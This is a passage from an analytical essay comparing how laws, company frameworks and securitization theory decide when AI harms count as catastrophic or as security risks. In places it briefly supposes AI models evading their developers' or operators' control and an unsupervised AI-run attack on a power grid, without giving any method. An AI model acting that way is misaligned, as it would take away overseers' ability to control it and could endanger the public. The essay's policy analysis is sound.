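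Finally, multiplying probability by impact can give a rare disaster and a steady loss the same score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 60,000 deaths and a certainty of 60 deaths both equal 60 expected deaths. Many people would pay more to prevent the first, because a country can recover from 60 deaths but might not recover from 60,000. The two would be far apart on the Dutch diagram.

### Cut-offs written for AI

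Legislators writing rules for AI have mostly set a single threshold rather than a scale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

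The harm must arise from a "single incident" and come about in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyber attack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold for reporting some incidents is much lower. For instance, developers must tell the state about a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not meet that condition.

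New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition that closely follows California's, including its threshold of 50 people and its single-incident requirement. Companies now face one standard instead of two, but the new wording does not cover financial losses spread over many events, which the earlier wording could have covered.

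The EU AI Act relies much less on numbers. It defines a "serious incident" as an AI system malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act uses a separate term, "systemic risk", only for general-purpose models. It covers significant effects on the EU market that result from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", when these can spread at scale. The only numerical threshold is based on computing rather than harm. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities powerful enough to pose such a risk.

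AI companies set much higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented ones. Because these levels depend on what a model can do, it can reach Critical before it has hurt anyone.

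Anthropic also sorts risks by capability. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of model. The first could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second could help expert teams make new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

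| Text | People | Money | Must it be one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | Yes, an incident or malfunction |
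| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in the definition |

These thresholds also imply exchange rates between money and casualties. California's equates each person killed or seriously injured with $20 million in losses, and OpenAI's with very roughly $100 million. Both make it harder than the Dutch scale does for financial loss alone to qualify a harm as catastrophic.

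### What the cut-offs leave out

The American thresholds and OpenAI's definition measure harm to life, health and property, but not to self-government or independence. Suppose a president used AI systems to cancel elections and arrest the opposition, causing 20 deaths and little property damage. The country would have lost its democracy, but the event would fall below California's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

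OpenAI also narrowed what it tracks. The first version of its framework included persuasion among the main risks, and the 2025 version moved it to other company policies. One test for tracking a risk is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of influence could still meet that test if people could not reverse it, but OpenAI tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself.

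The EU definitions come closest to covering self-government. Fundamental rights include the right to vote, and "society as a whole" could include a country's political order. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation of large populations as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess, along with weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. But manipulation requires someone or something to distort what people believe, and citizens who lose influence may understand exactly what is happening and still prefer the lower taxes.

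The Dutch criterion grades damage to institutions by how many are affected, how badly and for how long. This weakens one defence of the narrower American thresholds, which is that a court can count deaths and add up financial losses but cannot measure lost self-government. The grading still takes judgement, so it is a poor basis for fining a company. It would be good enough for duties to report or assess risks, which make up much of these laws.

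### Two harms on two scales

Two cases with invented figures illustrate the difference between a line and a scale. In the first, an attacker tells a powerful AI model to disable a national grid and leaves it to work alone. The blackout lasts four days in winter, kills 60 people and does $3 billion in damage. In the second, a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to 8,000 applicants from an ethnic minority over five years. They lose an average of $150,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, mostly because they could not buy a home or start a business.

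| Condition in SB 53 | Blackout | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Involves a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, by assumption | Almost certainly not |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Yes, 60 | No |
| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Perhaps, since much of the $3 billion may be lost output | Doubtful, because a refused applicant has not lost property |
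| A single incident | Yes | No, there are 8,000 decisions |
| A weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime, or a loss of control | Yes, an unsupervised cyber attack | No |

The blackout meets California's definition because it killed 60 people, even if a court rejected most of the $3 billion. But if the attacker had supervised the model closely and approved each step, the attack would no longer count as one without meaningful human oversight. The blackout would then be a catastrophe under the statute only if it met one of the other conditions, even with the same number of deaths.

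The lending case meets almost none of the criteria in the table, so it would not qualify even without the single-incident condition. It could be a serious incident under the EU AI Act because it breaches rules against discrimination, and the Act sets no minimum amount of harm for such breaches. But most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring do not apply until December 2027.

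On the Dutch scale, the two cases look much more alike. Suppose both happen in the Netherlands.

| Dutch criterion | Blackout | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | B | Does not apply |
| Costs | C | C, if analysts count the applicants' losses |
| Lack of basic necessities | D, if more than a million people go without heat | Does not apply |
| Disruption of daily life | D, if more than a million people cannot work, shop, study, use public facilities or get online | Does not apply |
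| Democratic institutions and rights | Does not apply | B, for limited damage to one right that lasts over half a year |
| Human rights | Does not apply | B, or C if analysts judge the scale to be large |

The blackout reaches D because of cold homes and closed shops, which California's definition does not count. The 60 deaths alone would not have made it a security matter. Lending discrimination reaches C on costs, and so counts as social disruption, if analysts accept the applicants' losses as lost income. They might not, because the scoring guide includes lost income but its examples mostly concern businesses.

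The C for costs also depends on the five-year window. If the same $1.2 billion had built up evenly over fifteen years, only $400 million would fall within any five, and the score would drop to B. The same total harm can therefore fall below a threshold if it builds up more slowly.

The lending case would probably score little or nothing on another Dutch criterion, social stability. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid tells analysts to score only events that change the long-term trend in society. Its example is riots triggered by a police shooting, whose underlying cause is a long process of discrimination and segregation. Analysts should ask whether the shooting and the reaction to it did lasting damage to relations between groups. By that rule, a bank that continues an old pattern of discrimination adds nothing to the score, though one that visibly worsens the pattern might.

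The comparison also depends on likelihood. Suppose the blackout has a 1 per cent chance of happening within five years, and the lending harm has a 30 per cent chance. On the Dutch diagram, the blackout is D for impact and C for likelihood, while the lending harm is C for impact and D for likelihood, so neither is clearly the greater risk.

Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected financial loss of $30 million for the blackout and $360 million for the lending, so the lending looks twelve times worse in money. The blackout also adds 0.6 expected deaths, but each death would have to count for $550 million to make the two risks equal, far more than any of the scales above implies. Someone who still thinks the blackout is the greater security risk needs a reason that this calculation leaves out. They might say that 60 deaths at once frighten a country in a way that 8,000 refused loans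 do not, or that a successful attack makes another more likely.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

The company that builds a model has an interest in where these thresholds are set. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Their paper comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and is mainly about military uses of AI.

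Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and that society then decides how much to accept, through elected representatives and regulators. He regarded it as a mark of an autocratic society when experts make that decision themselves.

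Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. Societal risk, in its modern sense, is the chance that one event kills many people. Individual risk is each person's yearly chance of dying. Someone who puts the individual first will think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Khlaaf and West report Starr's view that autocratic and military organisations give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies use both measures.

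By that standard, California's definition is lopsided, because its single-incident condition makes it a measure of societal risk alone. If an AI system caused 60 deaths in 60 separate accidents, each accident would fall far below the threshold, although the victims and their families would have lost as much as those in the blackout.

Nuclear thresholds also included limits on probability, which the AI cut-offs lack. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life, and a design target far below it. California's law defines how severe a catastrophe must be, but its only standard for likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It requires large developers to set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which leaves them to decide how much risk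 of a catastrophe is acceptable.

Khlaaf and West blame this state of affairs on two arguments, that America must win an AI arms race and that AI poses "existential" risks. They say technologists use both to justify adopting AI quickly and with weaker safeguards, which could leave military systems open to attack and so damage the security that the race is supposed to protect. The charge fits the arms-race argument better, because people who believe AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to want stricter limits, and many of them have called for development to slow down. But the charge does apply to companies that warn of extinction and then cite their rivals as a reason to keep developing AI.

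A company could also argue that legislators cannot write useful capability thresholds because they don't know what a model can do, and those capabilities change every few months. That is a good reason to let engineers design the tests, but not to let their employer decide what result is acceptable.

The division between estimating and deciding is also less clear than Starr suggested. Dutch ministers choose which risks to act on, as he would have wanted, but a working group of analysts sets the scoring rules. Those analysts decided that 100 deaths count as a security matter and 60 do not, and that damage to the Wadden Sea can outrank both a blackout's death toll and a breach of civil rights. They published every scoring band, so a member of parliament who disagrees with a threshold can at least identify it and propose another. The member could do the same with a company's threshold only after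 a law gave someone outside the company the power to change it.

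## Whether a harm becomes a security risk by being called one

In the theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s, a harm becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as one and the people whose agreement counts accept that. A scoring table, by contrast, gives the same result whether or not anyone has presented the harm as a security matter.

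### How securitization works

Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action rather than describing something, like making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver concludes that something is, by definition, a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so".

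*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the theory's five main components: an actor who raises the alarm, a referent object, an existential threat to it, exceptional measures, and an audience that accepts or rejects those measures. Suppose that on the second day of the invented winter blackout, the interior minister tells parliament that attackers armed with AI threaten the nation's survival. She asks for the power to shut down any AI model by decree and to read messages without a warrant. Her speech is a securitizing move. If parliament agrees, she has securitized the blackout. If parliament replies that the electricity company should buy better equipment, her move has failed, and the blackout remains a matter for regulators even if many people have died.

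Wæver's early essay gives elites nearly all the power, but in the later version of the theory the audience can refuse. In an example from Max's *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), the US government has presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but European companies, voters and officials who have had good experiences with the technology may not be persuaded. The theory is less clear about whose acceptance counts when members of the audience disagree. For example, Parliament might give the minister her powers while most voters think she is exaggerating.

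On this view, a list of core values cannot determine what counts as a security risk. A list may help a speaker persuade others, and a Chinese official, for example, can cite Article 2 of the National Security Law. But a government can list the electricity supply as vital and still treat every blackout as an engineering problem, or it can securitize something that appears on no list. Wæver quotes Hobbes, who gave the sovereign the right to judge both what threatens the peace and how to defend it.

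If speakers decide what counts as a security risk, harms to people with no powerful speaker tend to be left out. In the lending case, a minister is unlikely to call the treatment of the rejected borrowers a threat to the nation. In the hypothetical case about loss of influence, the ministers best placed to raise the alarm are saving money by handing work to AI systems. The theory can therefore explain why a government ignores a harm, but the government's silence is not evidence that the harm is small.

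Wæver criticises reformers who assume that more security is always better and who try to make the environment or welfare a security issue. The word "security" still suggests threat and defence, and it gives the state a leading role that may not help. For instance, a good regulator would probably do more about a bank's discrimination than emergency measures would.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

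Much official talk about AI is milder than the minister's speech. To describe it, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a framework by Mark Rhinard and colleagues that distinguishes between threat-based securitization, risk-based securitization and ordinary politics. The last row of the table is an invented example.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
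| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against the threat | Better management and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |
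| A speech about the grid | Attackers are about to destroy the country, so the army must take over the control rooms | AI is making attacks easier, so every control room needs a manual backup | Customers must decide how much extra to pay for a more reliable supply |

Baldwin's marginal approach belongs in the last column, although he uses the word "security" throughout. He wants governments to weigh protection against other goods, such as schools and parks, and a securitizing speaker tries to prevent that comparison. Using the word is therefore not enough to securitize an issue. A speaker can also securitize an issue without the word, by presenting it as a matter of survival and asking for emergency powers.

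The middle column is harder to defend because risk-based securitization differs little from careful regulation. In the original theory, securitization requires an existential threat and a readiness to break normal rules, and risk-based talk may involve neither. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells follow the scholar Olaf Corry in keeping the security label because these speakers still set the issue apart from conventional politics. But these speakers are asking for a safety margin, and an engineer who makes a bridge stronger than it needs to be builds one in without turning the bridge into a security issue.

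Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language to threat language, and would eventually like governments to handle AI through ordinary politics. They see drawbacks in both forms of securitization. Threat language can keep a country in permanent crisis, with more surveillance and less money for other things, while risk language can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to monitor themselves.

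### When the referent object is humanity

Buzan and Wæver later added the concept of macrosecuritization, in which a speaker presents a threat to something larger than a state and uses it to organise many smaller security concerns. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, did this in 2023 when it published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

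Humanity is a difficult referent object to mobilise around. There is no world government to take exceptional measures on its behalf, so a macrosecuritization needs the agreement of the major powers. In his 2023 dissertation, Nathan Sears found that past attempts had mainly failed because great powers put their own security first when they saw one another as threats. Buzan and Wæver suggest that states and civilisations last longer as referent objects because each has a clear rival, which strengthens its sense of identity. Humanity has had no such rival, though people could come to see AI systems as one.

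National securitization can still serve humanity by accident. A government that fears an AI-designed pathogen might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology and DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make other countries safer too. If the US government made AI companies guard their models more closely to keep China from copying them, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to the history of biological weapons, in which states first gave up their programmes for the sake of their own security and only later negotiated a ban.

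National securitization can also harm humanity. A government that believes a rival is about to build a decisive AI system might bomb the rival's data centres. Whether securitization helps humanity therefore depends on which danger a government fears and how it responds.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested these distinctions on 25 US texts from government bodies, from technical and scientific organisations and experts, and from CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, some drawn from the theory and some added after a first round of analysis, and counted how often each appeared.

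They applied the code "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "protection" 388, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. They also counted how often pairs of codes appeared together.

| Code | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 |

"Risk" is three times as common as "threat", so these figures are adjusted for how often each code appears. "Regulation" appears with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat" (5.8 against 1.8 per cent), and "security" appears with "threat" nearly twice as often as with "risk" (23 against 13 per cent). This fits the idea of two vocabularies. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat "militarization" as a sign of threat language, and it appears with both at about the same rate, between 2 and 3 per cent.

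The contrast is clearer between individual documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" makes up 20.32 per cent of the codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures are 3.34 and 10.67 per cent, and the report mentions China 696 times. In a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, "militarization" makes up 43.7 per cent.

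Two of the 25 texts treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify only one of them, a State Department text from September 2024 about an event on AI and sustainable development. It names no enemy, uses no military language and presents nothing as needing protection. The study doesn't report how many of the other texts used the language of threats and how many the language of risks, so it shows that both exist, but not which is more common.

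Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest two explanations for why some documents speak of threats and others of risks. Security bodies may talk about threats because that is their job, or the choice may depend on the administration, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. The two main examples fit both explanations, because one comes from a security commission under Trump and the other from the White House under Biden. Trump's 2020 executive order on the government's own use of AI leans towards risk language, which counts against the second explanation, but they rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

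In most of the technical and scientific texts, humanity was the referent object. The statement on extinction used threat language. By contrast, Chinese and Western scientists who met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety wrote of catastrophic risks and asked for governance rather than emergency powers. One exception to the focus on humanity was the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner presented the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as a main rival.

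For the government texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Nearly all of the texts treat AI as a security matter, as expected from this selection, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often American officials do so in general. The researchers also examined what speakers said but not whether their audiences agreed, so they identified securitizing moves but not which of them succeeded.

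### Three governments and one word

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, to see whether governments that all talk about AI safety mean the same thing by it. For China they used the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security.

A program moved a window of 15 terms through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in the same window. Guo and Zhang then scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

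NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "health" and 20 contain both. By chance, we would expect 5 windows to contain both, so the terms appear together four times as often as expected. Dividing log₂ 4 = 2 by −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.64 gives a score of about 0.35.

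Guo and Zhang also measured how many links each term has in the whole network and how influential it is, giving more weight to links to influential terms.

| | Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Term with the most links | Most influential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | High risk | Conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the rules |
| US | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Risk | Education |
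| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | *Anquan* | Generated content |

They conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable in each sector, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. Officials from all three could agree that AI safety matters and still have different referent objects in mind.

The American result is the weakest. In Guo and Zhang's counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows of the American texts. A moving window of 15 terms passes over each word 15 times, so a single use of each word would produce those counts. The claim that American policy equates safety with technical performance may therefore depend on a single sentence. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows and 715 of those also contain "safety".

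Guo and Zhang don't say how many documents they used. One of the American texts is Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so part of the American evidence was already out of date. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

Word patterns cannot show their broader claim that these differences make coordination "operationally impossible" through technical adjustment alone. Even without a shared definition of safety, two governments could agree to warn each other when an AI agent escapes its operators' control. They might have more trouble agreeing on which incidents to report. An American official might not think to mention a chatbot that spreads political rumours, while a Chinese official might regard it as a serious failure of *anquan*.

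### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments renamed the institutes that test advanced AI models, dropping the word "safety" from both names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, according to the government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

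The British institute's idea of security is broad enough to include fraud, although the EU's highest court refuses to treat even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. It is also too narrow to include the biased lending model. The press release calls the institute's subjects the most serious risks of AI, but doesn't explain why fraud belongs among them and discrimination does not.

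Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. He also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, so the institute's idea of security does not require a human adversary.

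Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among those worried by the move from safety to national security. Heidy Khlaaf warned in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that officials might give military AI systems superficial checks "under the banner of security" and approve them too early. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation made the opposite complaint in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), arguing that the institute was still too concerned with narrow risks and should have become a centre for putting AI to use.

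On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in rivals' AI systems and oppose what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The statement did not mention bias.

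Lutnick complained that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He was accusing his predecessors of the abuse that Wolfers warned about in 1952. But Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, called this language "somewhat contradictory", because the centre would uphold standards that were not supposed to limit innovators.

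MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change more favourably, as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) treats both renamings as part of a turn away from AI safety. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, doubted that the names would matter much. He told Axios, in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, that earlier efforts had been largely ineffective anyway, though he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a matter of censorship.

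In Wæver's terms, neither government securitized AI by changing a name, because neither took exceptional powers and companies continued to submit models for testing by agreement. The British change used the word "security" mainly to decide which harms to keep in scope, and it left bias out. Someone who shares Wæver's doubts could welcome this, since discrimination stays with regulators and courts. That is a good defence only if those bodies have the money and expertise to examine AI models. Otherwise, the government's best testers stop looking at bias and the regulators and courts can't make up for it.

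The institutes' names have not determined what they do. The British AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission without using the word "security", as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The American centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its parent body, NIST, has retitled its AI page *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised in September 2026) to match.

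### The autumn of 2026

Three events in the autumn of 2026 brought AI closer to the centre of American security policy. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), Trump then announced a new body to direct policy.

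The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems. The Force coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office.

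Whether a measure is exceptional depends on what counts as normal. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this ordinary politics because drug companies and aircraft makers face similar duties. But they think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

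| Act | What it involves | Is it exceptional? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Talks, and a channel for reporting incidents | No, rival states often talk about dangers |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises and independent auditors | No, it is weaker than the duties of an aircraft maker |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of federal policy by senior officials | Not so far, since it has announced no emergency powers |

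The Force's early plans suggest ordinary regulation or something weaker. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that it may let the industry set up an organisation to regulate itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims and take enforcement action, but he relies partly on existing laws about product liability and corporate responsibility. He also argues against a broad slowdown because America's adversaries would continue.

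Trump rejected the claim that would normally justify exceptional measures, repeatedly calling warnings about AI a "hoax". Company leaders were closer to being the securitizing actor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about the loss of control over AI and called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. The president, whose agreement they most needed, blamed "negative forces" for raising these concerns, so if theirs was a securitizing move, it failed with him, at least in public.

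The choice of officials suggests that the president sees AI as more than a business matter, since he would otherwise be unlikely to put his intelligence chief in charge of it. But the Force's stated task is to keep America in the lead, so the danger it is meant to prevent may be losing to a rival rather than harm from AI itself. Officials can also securitize an issue through practice, by handling it as a threat without making a speech about it, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

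Secrecy would be one sign that calling a harm a security risk had made it one. The American AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

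None of this proves that the White House has securitized AI. A small office that has lost its leaders might stop publishing for ordinary reasons, and the Associated Press reports no claim that national security required it to stop. The White House says Trump has formally established the Force and ordered a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. If officials later keep such findings from Congress on security grounds, the case for calling the measures exceptional will be much stronger.

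### Does the danger have to be real?

Welch, who treats security as an objective condition, would say that securitization theorists study the word "security" rather than security itself. On this view, a country whose grid control systems have a flaw that any attacker could exploit is insecure even if no one has called the flaw a security risk. If parliament grants emergency powers because it believes a minister's false report of an attack, the only new danger to the country is any that the powers themselves create.

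Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells can accept this. They write that securitizing an issue does not mean it truly endangers a state, only that somebody has persuasively portrayed it that way. On this reading, securitization theory explains which harms governments treat as security risks, while Welch is asking which harms actually are security risks. Wæver's claim that declaring something a security problem makes it one is stronger and conflicts directly with Welch's view. The claim holds for a harm's political status but not for the danger it poses, just as a court's verdict can make someone a convicted criminal without changing who committed the crime.

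Wolfers points out that every estimate of danger is a judgement. It therefore matters whose judgement a government acts on, which is why Wæver's question is relevant too. But some fallible judgements are better than others. An engineer who has tested the control systems is more likely to be right about them than a minister who wants new powers.

Rita Floyd, a British scholar of security and ethics, accepts that securitization is something people do and asks when it is morally justified. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she adapts just war theory to argue that securitization is justified only if there is a real existential threat, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the actors sincerely intend to protect it. They must also expect to do more good than harm and have a reasonable chance of success compared with the alternatives. The measures must fit the threat and respect certain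 human rights, and the government must end them when they are no longer justified.

Her conditions would restrain the interior minister even if parliament granted everything the minister asked for. A blackout that endangers lives could justify some emergency powers if the threat is grave enough to count as existential. Reading everyone's messages would be hard to justify if better control systems would do more to prevent another attack. Self-government surely deserves protection from the loss of influence, but emergency powers would have little chance of protecting it, because they would give still more control to the officials who had been handing control over.

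Floyd fills a gap in Wæver's account, because an audience can accept a securitizing move that is dishonest or cruel. But her first condition depends on the kind of objective danger that Welch insists on. For AI harms without precedent, people who agree on every moral principle could still disagree about whether the threat is real. They could use Floyd's conditions to identify the question they need to settle, but not to answer it.

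### Rejecting security altogether

In *Against security* (2000), the British political theorist Mark Neocleous argues that the concept of security is itself the problem. He notes that "security" once meant a careless and even sinful confidence, and that eighteenth-century liberals such as Adam Smith made it mean the safe possession of property. Drawing on Hegel and Marx, he argues that a market economy needs a class of people who are always close to poverty. Because those people may rebel, the state must constantly police society to keep property safe. On this account, security policy protects an economic order that keeps producing the insecurity the policy is supposed to cure.

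Neocleous therefore opposes attempts to get more attention for poverty or pollution by calling them security problems. Companies and governments helped cause these problems, and people need to argue about who gains from them. Once the problems are called threats, that argument tends to stop. The state can limit debate and watch its critics, while companies sell private protection to those who can afford it. He gives the example of a British terrorism bill that he expected the government to use against environmental groups.

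This argument is strongest for the lending case and the loss of influence. Both raise questions about who has power over whom, and a minister who declared them threats to the nation could avoid those questions while putting protesters under surveillance. The argument also gives a reason to be suspicious of an AI company that warns of a danger and then sells the defence against it.

The argument is weaker for the blackout. Neocleous shows how often states have used talk of security to protect property and silence opponents, but he doesn't show that it must always be used that way. Patients in a hospital that has lost power need someone to restore it and keep it on, whatever economic system they live under. If Neocleous refused to call that security, he would need another word for it, and a government that wanted emergency powers could abuse the new word just as easily.

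## Whether a lead in AI can be a core value

In 1952, Wolfers described how states acquire bases and security zones to protect things they already value, and how the bases and zones then become national values that need protection themselves. For example, a navy may want a base near a distant canal that its country's trade depends on. It then needs ships to defend the base, and perhaps a second base to supply the ships. Wolfers thought that a state that followed this logic to the end would stop only at world domination. Even that would not make it safe, because its enemies would then be inside its own borders, and he expected its fears to grow.

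A derived value is something a state values because it protects something else. A lead in AI, meaning more capable systems than any rival has, seems to be a derived value. Like the naval base, it may be changing from a means of security into a national interest, and then into something whose loss officials treat as a security harm in its own right.

### From a means to an objective

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) contains both of the first two steps. It lists among the country's available means a technology sector that supports the economy, gives the armed forces an edge and strengthens American influence. It also includes among its five "core, vital national interests" that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". These positions are compatible, since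 people can value something both for itself and for its uses, as they do their health. But the administration doesn't explain whether it values technological leadership for itself, for its uses, or both.

The third step came in August 2026 with the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), a companion to the earlier document. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, notes that the strategy is the first with that title since 1995. The strategy calls leadership in science and technology "itself a national security objective" and places foreign challenges to that leadership alongside challenges to military dominance and homeland defence.

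The administration wants the committee that screens foreign investment to consider American technology leadership when it assesses risks, and lists possible military uses as only one of the factors. A foreign purchase of an American AI company might therefore count as a security risk mainly because it would narrow America's lead.

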